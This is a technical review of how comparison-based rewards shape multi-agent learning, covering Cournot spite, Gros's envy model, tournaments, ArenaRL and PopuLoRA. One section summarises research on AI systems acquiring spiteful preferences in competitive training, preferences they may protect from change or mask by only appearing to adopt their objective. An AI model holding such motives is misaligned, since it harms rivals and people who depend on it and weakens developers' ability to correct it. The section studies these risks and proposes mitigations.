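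Arifovic and Maschek (2006), in *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model*, also re-examined individual learning and questioned whether it leads to the Cournot equilibrium. Vallee and Yildizoglu trace the dispute to how a firm evaluates strategies that it hasn't just played. If it estimates their profits at the last round's price, it ignores that producing more would lower that price. In the two-firm market, a firm at the Cournot price of 4 would expect to earn 20 from producing 5 units but would actually earn 15. Individual learners that estimate profits this way also drift to the competitive outcome, even though their reward contains no comparison and they copy nobody. Low profits alone therefore do not prove that agents have become spiteful. The journal version of Vallee and Yildizoglu's paper, *Convergence in the finite Cournot oligopoly with social and individual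 learning*, concludes that individual learning can reach the Cournot equilibrium if firms can discover how their own output affects the price.

### Spite in the crowding game

Extra output in the Cournot game hurts every rival, but an agent in Gros's crowding game hurts only those that choose the same option, so the number of agents matters far more in Gros's game. The derivation below uses the payoffs of that game but is this report's own, not Schaffer's or Gros's.

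Let there be M agents, and let R be an agent's own score. Its reward is R + ε(R − average R), where the average includes the agent itself. Collecting the terms, the reward equals

[1 + ε(1 − 1/M)] · (own score) − (ε/M) · (sum of the other agents' scores)

Suppose the agent picks option i, which m others are using. Its own score is v_i − κm. Its arrival also costs each of those m agents κ, so the sum of the others' scores falls by κm. Apart from a constant that the agent can't influence, its reward is

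[1 + ε(1 − 1/M)] · v_i − κm · [1 + ε(1 − 2/M)]

Dividing by the first bracket doesn't change which option is best. The agent therefore behaves exactly as it would under absolute reward with a smaller crowding penalty:

effective κ = κ · [1 + ε(1 − 2/M)] / [1 + ε(1 − 1/M)]

The penalty shrinks because a collision hurts the rivals too, and under relative reward their loss is partly the agent's gain. These are the effective penalties as a fraction of κ:

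| Number of agents | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | Very large ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.99 |

With two agents, the effective penalty approaches zero as ε grows, because a collision reduces both rewards equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged. In the earlier example, where the options are worth 1.0 and 0.9 and κ is 0.3, the agent on the poorer option will join the other once the effective penalty is below 0.1, which happens when ε exceeds 4. Both agents then earn 0.7, instead of 1.0 and 0.9. The agent that moved has given up 0.2 to reduce its rival's reward by 0.3, which makes their rewards equal.

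With 100 agents, even unlimited envy lowers the penalty by only about 1%. The agents should end up almost where absolute reward would leave them, with scores that are unequal but barely lower, and without classes. Because the game is still a crowding game, agents that improve one at a time are still guaranteed to stop at an equilibrium in pure strategies.

This prediction differs from Gros's because the comparison enters the agents' decisions differently. In Gros's update rule, an agent treats the population's average as the same whichever option it chooses, so it gets no credit for lowering another agent's score. In the view described here, the agent's choice changes the average, so harming a rival raises the agent's relative reward, though only very slightly when there are many agents. A designer who adds comparison to a reward could therefore get classes, spite or hardly any change, depending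 on the formula and on how many rivals each agent can affect.

### From harmful behaviour to a wish to harm

The firms in these models harm each other because they benefit from it. An AI system trained under similar pressure might come to value the harm itself and keep causing it after training, when it no longer benefits. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) develop this concern in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies catastrophic conflict between AI systems. They call an agent spiteful if, at least in some conditions, it wants to frustrate what others want as an end in itself. This definition is narrower than Schaffer's, since a firm can overproduce to survive without having any such desire.

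They describe two ways in which competition could favour such a motive. First, if a trainer keeps whichever agent scores highest, an agent can raise its chance of being kept by lowering the others' scores, so an agent that generally wants to harm competitors will tend to do what the trainer rewards. Second, rivals may give in to an agent that they believe will fight whatever the consequences. They also think the motive could arise without competition in training, for example if an agent imitates people who retaliate when it doesn't benefit them.

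They worry more about a motive than a habit because agents tend to protect their preferences, so a preference might outlast other features of their behaviour. A spiteful preference could also make conflict more likely. When a fight over resources would destroy some of them, a spiteful agent counts its opponent's loss as partial compensation for its own, so it has less reason to settle. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) gives a similar result, using a model of war based on Schaffer's concept. The players in the model fight rather than accept some peaceful divisions of resources that they would accept in a Nash equilibrium.

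Macé and colleagues therefore recommend that developers select models on absolute performance when the candidates interact with one another. They also suggest rewarding agents for benefiting others, and replacing games that one side must lose with tasks that teach the same skills. They exempt training schemes that need opponents, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help people judge the answer.

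In the duopoly, selecting agents on absolute profit might not be enough to remove the motive to outdo rivals. Suppose firm 1 cares only about the profit difference and always produces 6, and firm 2, a profit maximiser, learns this. Firm 2's best reply is to produce 3. The price is then 3, and firm 1 earns 18, more than the 16 it would have earned as a profit maximiser. A trainer looking only at absolute profit would keep firm 1 and its concern with the profit difference. The advantage lasts only while rivals respond by producing less, since two firms like firm 1 would earn nothing. Macé and colleagues address this case separately and suggest that developers remove games in which one player's boldness makes boldness less worthwhile for the other. The Cournot game is one of these.

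It is less certain that training would produce a motive at all, because an agent could simply learn to overproduce in this market. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, a theoretical paper from the same centre, examines when evolution favours altruism or spite over fixed rules of behaviour if complex strategies are penalised. In a single game, the penalty favours a simple fixed action. Across many games, having a separate rule for each adds complexity, so a general preference about other agents' welfare can be stable again. If this result carries over to trained models, relative reward would be a greater concern across varied games than in a single game.

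Macé and colleagues expect their measures to matter most if developers fail to give an AI system the goals they intended, but they are not confident that reducing spite in such a system is possible. It's unclear how much influence developers would have over its remaining preferences. If early motives become lasting goals, developers would need to predict both which motives training creates and which goals those motives become. If early motives have no lasting effect, the choice of reward could still matter, but only if the system adopts the objective it was trained on and does not merely act as though it had. Macé and colleagues pursue the idea partly because some of the measures may require few resources.

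The motive is also hard to test for, because an agent may have good reason to punish others. Punishment can deter cheating, and an agent that never punished would be easy to exploit. One informative test would be to train identical models, some on absolute reward and others on relative reward, then place them all in a new task where an agent must give up some of its own score to lower another's and gains no advantage by doing so, now or later. If only the models trained on relative reward lowered others' scores, that would be evidence of a lasting wish to cause harm.

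Removing spite could also backfire. Hostile rivals might make worse offers to an AI system that shares human values if they think it is less willing to fight. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, since rivals may not know how the system was trained or may already have committed to a course of action. They judge measures to remove spite "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative".

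## The view that ranking is a sound training signal

Defenders of comparison mainly argue that it can remove luck from a score. Economists developed this argument in the 1980s to explain why firms reward people for outperforming their colleagues. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, considered a vice-president whose salary triples on promotion to president. The person's skills cannot have tripled in a day, so Lazear and Rosen explained the president's salary as a prize that motivates everyone still competing for the job.

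### Luck that affects everyone equally

Suppose agents A and B normally score 10 each, but an easy round adds 5 to both scores and a hard round subtracts 5 from both. A plays its usual strategy in an easy round, then tries a new strategy, worth one point more, in a hard round.

| Conditions | A's strategy | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (+5) | Usual | 15 | 15 | 0 |
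| Hard (−5) | New | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Judged by A's own score, the new strategy looks nine points worse. A's lead correctly shows that it is one point better, because the change in conditions cancels out. A ranking also cancels out that change, since A moves from a tie to first place.

However, comparison adds the rival's luck to the signal. Suppose each agent's private luck has a variance of 1 and the shared conditions have a variance of 25. An agent's score then has a variance of 26 and its lead over the rival has a variance of only 2, so a trainer using raw scores needs about 13 times as many rounds to detect the same improvement. If the conditions never change, the score's variance falls to 1 but the lead's stays at 2, so comparison doubles the variance.

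Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, proved a general version of this for any number of workers who dislike risk. The best individual contracts outperform the best tournament when there is no shared shock, but the tournament does better when the shock is large enough. With enough contestants, an employer who cannot observe the shock does as well with a tournament as one who can.

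A learning algorithm usually maximises its average reward, so it resembles a worker who is indifferent to risk. Lazear and Rosen found that such workers make the same effort whether a firm pays them by output or by rank. Noise still slows training, but shared shocks average out over enough rounds. If the agents cannot affect one another, the argument for relative reward is therefore mainly that it speeds up learning. A trainer with a simulator can often get the same benefit without rivals by running one agent twice under identical conditions.

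### Prizes for identical contestants

A tournament gives identical contestants unequal rewards by design. In Lazear and Rosen's model, two workers each choose an effort μ, which sets their average output, and luck does the rest. The worker with the higher output receives a prize W₁ and the other receives W₂. Each worker increases effort until

cost of a little more effort = (W₁ − W₂) · g(0)

where g(0) measures how much a little more effort raises the chance of winning when the two are level. Only the gap between the prizes affects effort.

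For example, suppose each unit of output is worth 1 and effort μ costs μ²/2, so that the best effort is 1. If each worker's luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the prizes in the model are about 1.89 and 0.11. The workers make the same effort, but one earns about seventeen times as much as the other. Luck alone determines who wins, and in a repeated contest each round's luck would be new, so no worker would stay at the bottom as Gros's lower-class agents do.

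The equilibrium also depends on luck. If the standard deviation falls to 0.1, the same formula gives prizes of about 1.18 and 0.82. A worker who makes an effort of 1 gets 0.5 on average after the cost of effort. A worker who makes no effort almost certainly loses but keeps 0.82, which is better. The rival can then win with much less effort, which gives the first worker a reason to compete again. Lazear and Rosen note that with too little luck, no equilibrium in pure strategies exists. The same could be true of software agents whose scores contain little noise, so a trainer who reduces noise to make a ranking more accurate might also make the contest less stable.

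### Prizes that reward sabotage

The model assumes that workers cannot affect each other's output. Later work drops that assumption and finds that prizes for rank also reward sabotage, which closely resembles the spite that evolutionary theory predicts. Lazear (1989) argues in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* that when pay depends on comparison, narrower pay differences reduce uncooperative behaviour, so some narrowing benefits the firm.

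Experiments with people support the concern. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) compared tournaments with payment by output and found that tournaments increased effort only when participants had no opportunity for office politics. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, a laboratory experiment, a wider gap between prizes increased both effort and sabotage. Calling the destructive option "sabotage" reduced its use, but it is unclear whether a label would restrain a software agent trained only on its rank.

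*Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* rejects a reward for winning alone because, it says, such a reward destabilises training, gives feedback too rarely and leads agents to concentrate on interfering with one another. Instead, each agent's reward on every lap is its lead in seconds, with a bonus for winning. This reward is still relative, but it also depends on the size of the lead. The agents start with a racing policy trained only to minimise race time, which stays frozen while an added module learns to respond to the opponent. The paper's objections to rewarding only wins are reasons for its design, not results of an experiment comparing the two rewards.

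### When subtracting an average changes nothing

Many training programs subtract a group's average from each reward. This resembles comparison with peers, but it need not change what an agent learns. If one action earns 7, another earns 5 and the average is 4, the rewards after subtraction are 3 and 1, so the first action is still better by 2.

The same holds for policy gradient. Write π(a) for the probability of action a, and b for the amount subtracted. On average, the subtraction changes the gradient by

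−b · Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = −b · ∇Σ π(a) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1, and a constant has no gradient. The baseline therefore favours no action over another. Including the agent's own reward in an average of N agents does no harm either, provided that the agent cannot affect the others. It only shrinks the differences between actions by a factor of 1 − 1/N.

The cancellation fails if the agent's action changes the average by changing other agents' scores. In the two-firm market, a firm that raises its output from 4 units to 5 lowers its own profit by 1 and its rival's by 4, so its lead over the average rises from 0 to 1.5. Absolute reward therefore favours producing 4 units, while relative reward favours 5.

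Gros's comparison term changes behaviour for another reason. The update rule treats the population's average as fixed, so an ordinary baseline would be harmless, but the factor p_i makes the bonus or penalty differ between options. If it were the same for every option, it would cancel out of the replicator equation, and the envy weight would not affect the agents' choices. The split into classes therefore depends on how the comparison enters the reward, and subtracting a group average is not enough to produce it.

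### Additions that preserve equilibria

For games with many steps, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, identify a larger family of safe additions. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state of the game and is zero when the game ends. At each step the agent receives an extra reward of

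γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole game, all these payments cancel except −Φ(starting state), which the agent cannot influence. Lu and colleagues prove that the original game and the altered one have exactly the same Nash equilibria, even if each player has a different potential. They also prove a converse. For any extra reward that depends on the two states but lacks this form, there can be a game whose equilibria it changes.

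A potential can include a comparison with a rival. Let Φ be the agent's current lead, with γ = 1, and suppose the lead goes from 0 to 2, 5 and 3 before the game ends. The extra rewards are +2, +3, −2 and then −3 when the game ends, which add up to zero. The agent gets early feedback on whether it is gaining on its rival, but no lasting reward for being ahead. The Formula 1 reward does not cancel in this way, because the agent keeps what it receives for its lead on each lap.

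In a single-round game, the only potential-based addition to the reward is a constant, which is a baseline. A reward for a firm's lead over its rival is not potential-based, because the lead depends on what the firm produces.

The theorem covers which equilibria exist, but not whether learning agents settle into one or which one they reach. In the crowding game, a safe addition could still affect which agent gets the better option.

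### Ranking one model's attempts

The case for ranking is especially clear when answers can't be scored reliably. A trip plan, for example, has no single correct answer, so trainers often ask another model to grade the plans a language model writes. *ArenaRL* reports that as the planning model improves, the grades bunch together, for instance between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. Random variation in the grading is then about as large as the real differences between plans. GRPO, a common training method, subtracts the group's average grade and divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies this noise when the grades are close.

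ArenaRL replaces the separate grades with a tournament:

1. The model makes N attempts at one task. It produces one by always choosing its most probable next word and the others with some randomness.
2. A judge model compares every other attempt with the first one and uses the results to seed the tournament. It examines the reasoning and the use of tools as well as the answer, and it judges each pair in both orders to offset any preference for the attempt it reads first.
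3. The attempts play a knockout tournament in which the highest seed meets the lowest. Those that survive longer rank higher, and average scores from earlier comparisons break ties.
4. The best attempt has rank 0 and the worst has rank N − 1. Each receives a reward of 1 − rank/(N − 1).
5. The program subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. It then makes attempts with positive results more probable and those with negative results less probable.

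With five attempts, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.354.

| Place | Rank | Reward | Standardised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1.00 | +1.41 |
| Second | 1 | 0.75 | +0.71 |
| Third | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0.25 | −0.71 |
| Fifth | 4 | 0.00 | −1.41 |

Ranks ignore how much better one attempt is than another, so the method depends on the judge putting the attempts in the right order. With 16 attempts, the seeding and the knockout take 30 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 120. In a test with groups of eight, the seeded knockout did almost as well as comparing every pair, with win rates of 32.5% and 32.9% respectively.

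The win rate is the share of decided comparisons in which judges preferred the trained model's work to a reference answer from a stronger commercial model. On travel planning, ArenaRL reached 41.8%, against 16.4% for GRPO and 17.2% for GSPO, a related method. On research tasks, it reached 64.3%, against 25.2% for each of the other two. On writing tasks, its average score was 80.3, against 73.6 for GRPO and 73.0 for GSPO.

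Ranking may not account for the whole difference. The judge for GRPO and GSPO received only the final answer, whereas ArenaRL's judge also received the steps that led to it. One of the two judges that evaluated the results was also used in training, although the evaluations agreed with human judgements 73.9% of the time. ArenaRL's travel result depended on group size too, rising from 20.8% with two attempts per group to 41.8% with sixteen.

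Ranking can also change which behaviour the training favours, even when attempts cannot affect one another. Suppose a cautious plan always scores 1, and a bold plan scores 10 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. The bold plan has the higher average, about 3.3, but the cautious plan wins two out of three comparisons between them. Ranking therefore favours the cautious plan, whereas subtracting an average from the scores would still favour the bold one.

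ArenaRL trains a single model, so no agent can gain from another's loss or sink into a lower class. The model also produces its attempts separately, so one attempt cannot sabotage another. ArenaRL's results support ranking as a way to measure quality, but they cannot test Gros's prediction about a population of agents.

### Populations that compete

League training ranks or matches agents that have separate weights. DeepMind's AlphaStar, an early landmark, reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. Its agents played against current and past members of a league, and some of them, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in others. The designers assigned these roles in advance, so the league's distinct groups did not emerge from comparison among identical agents.

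*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) adapts AlphaStar's method of choosing opponents to language models. Its main population has four teachers, which write programming problems, and four students, which solve them. All eight share one frozen seven-billion-parameter model, and each has its own adapter, a small set of additional trainable weights. A chess-style rating system tracks their results, and the matching rule favours pairs that are close to evenly balanced.

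A student earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. This reward is absolute, although the teacher affects how hard it is to earn. A teacher earns 1 minus the fraction of the student's attempts that succeed, so if two attempts out of eight succeed, it earns 0.75. However, it earns 0 if none succeed and −1 for an invalid problem. The teacher therefore gains from the student's failures only if some attempts succeed, because an impossible problem earns it no more than one the student always solves.

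The trainer also selects by rank. Every ten training steps, it replaces the lowest-rated teacher and the lowest-rated student with new adapters, each made by altering a highly rated adapter or combining two.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared this population with a single model that writes problems and solves them itself. The single model soon solved nearly everything it wrote, but only because the problems had become easy. By step 100, one problem required only multiplying a number by three. In the population, problems became more complex and varied throughout the 200 steps.

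The population also did better on tests that it had not trained on, though by less than the difference in problems might suggest. Over ten coding and mathematics benchmarks, the single model averaged 42.3%, the four teachers 44.9% and the four students 45.5%. The reported spread in the single model's average was about three points, roughly as large as the gap between it and the population. Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe gains on every benchmark, but in their detailed results the population is slightly behind on two of the mathematics tests.

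Most of the gain may not require a population. One teacher and one student alone averaged 44.9% and 45.4%, so Creus Castanyer and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to separating the two roles. The larger population's clearest advantage was on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, where it scored about 27%, compared with about 17% for the single pair.

The agents' ratings did spread out from a shared starting value of 25, and by the middle of training both roles had distinct high and low performers. Their abilities differed much less. Within each role, average benchmark scores had a standard deviation of just over one percentage point. Ratings depend on who beats whom, so they can separate agents of nearly equal skill. The trainer also keeps replacing the lowest-rated agents with descendants of the highest-rated, which works against a lasting lower class. PopuLoRA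 therefore shows some specialisation without clear stratification, but a population without such replacement would be a fairer test.

However, the students' success rate kept rising and falling as teachers found harder problems and students learned to solve them. These swings were stronger in the populations of eight and sixteen adapters than with a single pair. This training is unstable by the definition used for rock-paper-scissors, but the problems kept getting more complex, so the agents were not simply returning to old strategies. The single model's training stabilized, but on problems that were too easy to teach it much.

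## Whether the class result holds for agents that learn by other rules

The classes in Gros's simulations depend on how comparison enters the reward and how the agents learn. Gros multiplies the comparison with peers by p_i, the agent's own probability of choosing option i, and updates the probabilities with the replicator equation. Most training programs do neither. The analysis of p_i below and the calculations that apply other learning rules to the envy model are this report's own.

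### What the factor p_i does

In the envy model, comparison adds ε · p_i · log(R / R̄) to the payoff of option i. If a designer drops the factor p_i, every option gets the same addition, which cancels out of the replicator equation as a baseline would. In the stepwise version that Gros ran, the addition slightly changes the speed of learning, as changing the constant 20 would, but not the resting points.

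In the two-agent game, A takes the 1.0 option, B takes the 0.9 option, and the agents compare scores. With p_i, B's penalty of 0.054ε applies only to its usual option, so B starts joining A once ε exceeds about 3.7. Without p_i, the penalty applies to both options. B gets 0.9 − 0.054ε for staying and 0.7 − 0.054ε for joining A, so B stays no matter how large ε is. A population of 100 could likewise settle only where it would settle without envy, and no lower class would form.

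With p_i in place, the average of the envy term over an agent's choices is

ε · log(R / R̄) · Σ p_i²

a formula that Gros also uses. The sum Σ p_i² is the probability that the agent picks the same option in two separate rounds. It is 1 for a pure strategy and 1/n for an agent that divides its choices evenly among n options. An agent below the average can therefore shrink its penalty by spreading its choices, while an agent above the average earns its full bonus only by repeating one choice.

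In the run with ε = 0.8, a lower-class agent would receive a penalty of 0.30 if it always picked one option, but only 0.006 if it spread its choices evenly over 50. An upper-class agent receives a bonus of about 0.65, and if its standing stayed the same, it would lose half of that by splitting its choices evenly between two options.

The envy term gives agents an incentive to vary their choices when they are behind and to stop varying them when they are ahead. *Collective strategy condensation* states this as an assumption about envy. Comparison determines only which of the two incentives an agent receives.

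The same paper suggests that other models with its three features (unequal options, crowding and comparison) would behave similarly. But the version without p_i has all three and produces no classes. The reward based on an agent's lead over the average also produced none, and barely changed the behaviour of 100 agents in the crowding game. The three features are therefore not enough to produce classes without a rule that makes agents explore when they fall behind. Every variation that *Collective strategy condensation towards class-separated societies* simulates keeps p_i, so none of them tests the three features without it.

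Gros also interprets the lower agents' switches to other agents' options as malicious envy, the wish to pull somebody down, but the model's incentives don't require that reading. The update rule doesn't reward B for lowering A's score, and B joins A only because the envy term penalises B for repeating its usual choice.

An ordinary training environment would not supply p_i, because it receives the action an agent took, not the probability with which the agent chose it. It would therefore give the same comparison bonus after any action. A trainer could reproduce Gros's term with little code, by reading the probability from the agent's network and multiplying the bonus by it, but would have to do so deliberately.

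### From trial and error to the replicator equation

A simple trial-and-error rule named after the economist John Cross follows the replicator equation as its steps shrink. Under this rule, an agent that picks option i and receives a payoff u between 0 and 1 changes its probabilities as follows:

p_i becomes p_i + αu(1 − p_i), and every other p_j becomes p_j − αu·p_j

where α is the step size. If the agent picks an option with a probability of 0.5, earns 0.9 and has a step size of 0.1, the probability rises to 0.545. Any positive payoff strengthens the option that earned it, but better options gain more each time. Averaged over the agent's choices, the change in p_i is α · p_i · (u_i − ū), which is the replicator equation multiplied by the step size.

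*Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) gives conditions under which a broader family of reinforcement rules follows the replicator equation as the steps shrink. Where those conditions fail, agents also show probability matching, which means they tend to choose options in proportion to how often each one succeeds instead of settling on the best one. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) describes several other reinforcement rules that lead to the same equation.

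An agent that learned by Cross's rule in small steps from Gros's payoffs, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, would therefore follow Gros's dynamics closely for a while. But the result covers only a fixed stretch of time, and a class structure matters mainly if it lasts. The result also applies only to agents that store one probability per option, while most modern agents are neural networks that learn by policy gradient.

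### Policy gradient and the options an agent has dropped

A typical policy-gradient agent holds a numerical preference y_i for each option and converts the preferences into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes p_i proportional to e^(y_i). Write A_i for option i's payoff minus the agent's average payoff. Under the replicator equation, each preference changes at the rate A_i. Under policy gradient it changes at the rate p_i · A_i, because a preference for a rarely chosen option has little effect on expected reward. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compare the resulting equations for the probabilities:

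Replicator: dp_i/dt = p_i · A_i

Policy gradient: dp_i/dt = p_i · (p_i · A_i − Σ_j p_j² · A_j)

The extra factor makes an agent very slow to return to an option it has dropped. Suppose A always picks the 1.0 option and rewards involve no comparison. B would then earn 0.9 from the other option and 0.7 from joining A. The table gives the time B takes to reach a 50% chance of picking its better option, in the time units of the two equations.

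| B's starting probability | Replicator | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 33 |
| 1% | 23 | 270 |
| 0.1% | 35 | 2,530 |

Hennes and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match. The opponent showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The researchers measured how far the learner's total reward fell short of what the best fixed choice would have earned. With policy gradient, the shortfall grew as the game got longer. When they added a third action that always lost, the shortfall grew in proportion to the number of rounds, because the learner was slow to abandon heads. Hedge, a discrete-time counterpart of the replicator equation, had a nearly constant shortfall in both cases.

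The slowdown matters for the envy model because a lower-class agent has to spread its probability over dozens of options. With 100 options, an even spread gives each a probability of 1%. A policy-gradient agent that had already concentrated on a few options would need far longer to learn such a strategy, and training might end first. The random starting probabilities would also have more influence, since the probabilities of options that began slightly ahead would grow faster.

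The two rules share their resting points if the agent treats the envy term as an ordinary reward. Under both, the probabilities stop changing when all options still in use give the same reward. But agents that settle at a shared resting point under one rule may move away from it under the other, so Gros's stability tests don't carry over.

Hennes and colleagues remove the extra factor by changing one line of the training program so that it skips the gradient through the softmax. Their method, NeuRD, applies the replicator equation to neural networks and would be the closest neural counterpart to the rule Gros used.

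### How much of the envy term a gradient learner counts

Policy gradient has a further complication when the reward depends on the agent's own probabilities. The exact gradient of expected reward includes two effects of raising p_i. The agent collects option i's payoff more often, and the payoff itself changes because p_i is part of the envy term. If log(R / R̄) stays fixed, the derivative is

v_i − κ · (sum of the other agents' probabilities of choosing i) + 2ε · p_i · log(R / R̄)

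The exact gradient has 2ε where the replicator equation has ε, so a learner that follows the gradient gives the envy term twice the weight. In the two-agent game, B would start joining A at an ε of about 1.85 instead of 3.7. With κ = 0.3 and ε = 0.8, agents would converge on a shared strategy if their reward were below 83% of the average, compared with 69% under Gros's rule. The two rules therefore have different resting points, and the gap between any classes that formed would also differ.

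Standard policy-gradient programs don't compute this derivative. They sample actions, treat each reward as a number from the environment and make actions that earn high rewards more likely. This includes the first effect but not the second, so it counts the envy term once. Two programs described as policy gradient could therefore produce different populations from the same reward, depending on whether the designer wrote the envy term into the environment or the training objective.

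Agents that learn a value for each option also count the term once, because they estimate each option's reward under their current strategy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a related result by Bell and colleagues that when rewards depend directly on the agent's policy, value learners can settle only on a policy that still looks best given the rewards it generates. That policy need not be the one that earns the most reward.

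Holding log(R / R̄) fixed is an assumption. A learner that differentiated the whole formula would also account for how its choices affect its own standing. Suppose B still earns 0.9 and the average is still 0.95, but the population is so large that B can't move the average. For each unit of probability that B shifted to A's option, it would avoid 0.11ε of the comparison penalty but lose 0.22ε through its lower standing, as well as 0.2 of its score. B would never start joining A, at any envy weight. It might still spread to options that reduce its score less, so classes could still form, but the mechanism is weaker than under Gros's rule.

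### Groups of learners that earn the same

Identical policy-gradient learners can divide into groups even when their reward contains no comparison with peers. In *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) simulated populations of 200,000 agents, each with its own softmax policy. At every step, the program paired the agents at random, each pair played a simple game once, which was the only source of reward, and each agent then made one learning update.

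In rock-paper-scissors, policy-gradient agents wandered at first as they met all kinds of opponents. They then split into three groups of equal size, one almost always playing rock, one paper and one scissors. Bouteiller and colleagues trace this to the softmax. Once an agent plays rock nearly all the time, its gradient towards the other actions is close to zero and it gets stuck. The same slowdown appears in B's times above.

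The groups lasted about 4,000 steps, until random drift made one slightly larger than the others. A few agents then switched to the action that beats the majority, that action became the new majority choice, and the population began to cycle.

A second type of agent used learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA. A LOLA agent predicts how its opponent will update after the current round and takes that into account when choosing its own update. Populations that included these agents quickly reached the mixed equilibrium, even when 70% of the population used ordinary policy gradient.

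Anticipation didn't prevent division in every game. In Hawk-Dove, two players compete for food. A hawk takes everything from a dove, two doves share, and two hawks injure each other. Both kinds of population split into agents that nearly always played hawk and agents that nearly always played dove, although a single agent training against itself learned to mix the two.

These groups are not classes by the definition used for the envy model, because no gap separates their rewards. In rock-paper-scissors, three equal groups all average zero. In Hawk-Dove, if two hawks that fight each lose 2 points, the population balances at one-third hawks, and hawks and doves both average two-thirds of a point. An experimenter who saw only the agents' strategies could easily mistake such groups for an upper and a lower class.

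The equal rewards depend on random pairing. Bouteiller and colleagues point out that if each pair stayed together, it would end up with one hawk and one dove. The hawk would earn 2 in every round and the dove nothing.

### Agents that never stop exploring

Gros's agents can drop an option completely, but many training methods prevent this. In Q-learning, an agent estimates the value of each option and usually picks the best, with some randomness set by a number called the temperature, τ. At rest, the ratio between the probabilities of two options is e^(difference in payoff / τ). Garrido-Merchán gives the equation for a version of Q-learning that updates all the estimates at a balanced rate:

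dp_i/dt = (p_i / τ) · (u_i − ū) − p_i · (log p_i − Σ_j p_j · log p_j)

The first part is the replicator equation divided by the temperature. The second pushes the agent towards choosing all options equally often. The equation is only approximate for ordinary Q-learning, which updates just the option last tried. Garrido-Merchán notes that the second part also appears in policy optimisation with an entropy bonus, a common reward for keeping choices varied. Unlike Gros's term, an ordinary entropy bonus has the same weight for every agent, whether it is ahead or behind.

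Exploration can make equal agents behave alike when they would otherwise diverge. In the two-agent crowding game without comparison, A and B end up on different options if they explore little. Once the temperature τ exceeds 0.15, they have only one resting point, at which both pick the 1.0 option about 58% of the time. At this temperature, an agent is about twice as likely to pick an option worth 0.1 more. Each agent then earns about 0.80, compared with 1.0 and 0.9 when they pick different options.

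With 100 agents and 100 options, far less exploration is enough to keep equal agents playing the same strategy. Suppose all agents play the same mixed strategy, and then one starts picking option i slightly more often and another slightly less, each by δ. Crowding gives the first agent an extra payoff of κδ on that option, which raises its preference by κδ/τ. Exploration pulls the preference back by δ/p_i. The difference shrinks if τ is larger than κ · p_i for every option. In the common strategy that Gros derives, no option has a probability above about 2%, so with κ = 0.3 the threshold for τ is about 0.006. An agent at that temperature is still selective, since an option worth only 0.01 more gets about five times the probability.

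The envy term hardly affects this threshold because it is zero when rewards are equal. What Gros calls communism, which broke down in every simulation, would therefore survive small disturbances among agents that explore a little. Classes could still exist at the same temperature. An agent that already concentrates on one option avoids colliding with itself, so dislodging it would take much more exploration. Between these two levels of exploration, the starting probabilities could determine whether the population ends up equal or divided.

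A remark in *Collective strategy condensation* suggests the same conclusion. Gros compares agents to particles and notes that above zero temperature, particles can always swap places, which makes the agents' strategies identical. The envy model describes agents at zero temperature, which always choose the best option.

General theorems support the idea that exploration equalises agents in ordinary games. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) cites a proof that in any finite game, the continuous form of Q-learning with enough exploration converges to a single resting point from every starting strategy that gives each option some probability. Identical agents must have the same strategy at that point, because if two had different strategies, swapping them would produce a second resting point. The theorem does not directly cover Gros's envy term, because that term depends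 on the agent's own probabilities.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) proves a stronger result for a family of competitive games, in which learning leads to a single outcome if every agent explores, however little. In an example with seven agents, learning without exploration led to several equilibria, and in such games an agent's reward can differ between equilibria. Several outcomes remained possible when only some of the agents explored. If trainers switch off exploration for the best performers, the population might therefore behave more like Gros's than one in which every agent keeps exploring.

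### Training methods that respond to an agent's standing

The practical methods most similar to the envy term treat an agent differently when it is doing badly. One of them, "win or learn fast" (WoLF), gives an agent a large step size when it is losing and a small one when it is winning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the common version, WoLF-PHC, keeps a running average of the agent's past policies. The agent counts as losing if its current policy has a lower estimated value than that average.

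WoLF-PHC compares an agent with its own past policies rather than with its peers, and it needs only the agent's own absolute reward. Maisonhaute and colleagues report that WoLF-PHC reaches the Nash equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, whereas the same method with a constant step size doesn't. The winning agent changes its policy more slowly, which gives the losing agent a steadier opponent to learn from.

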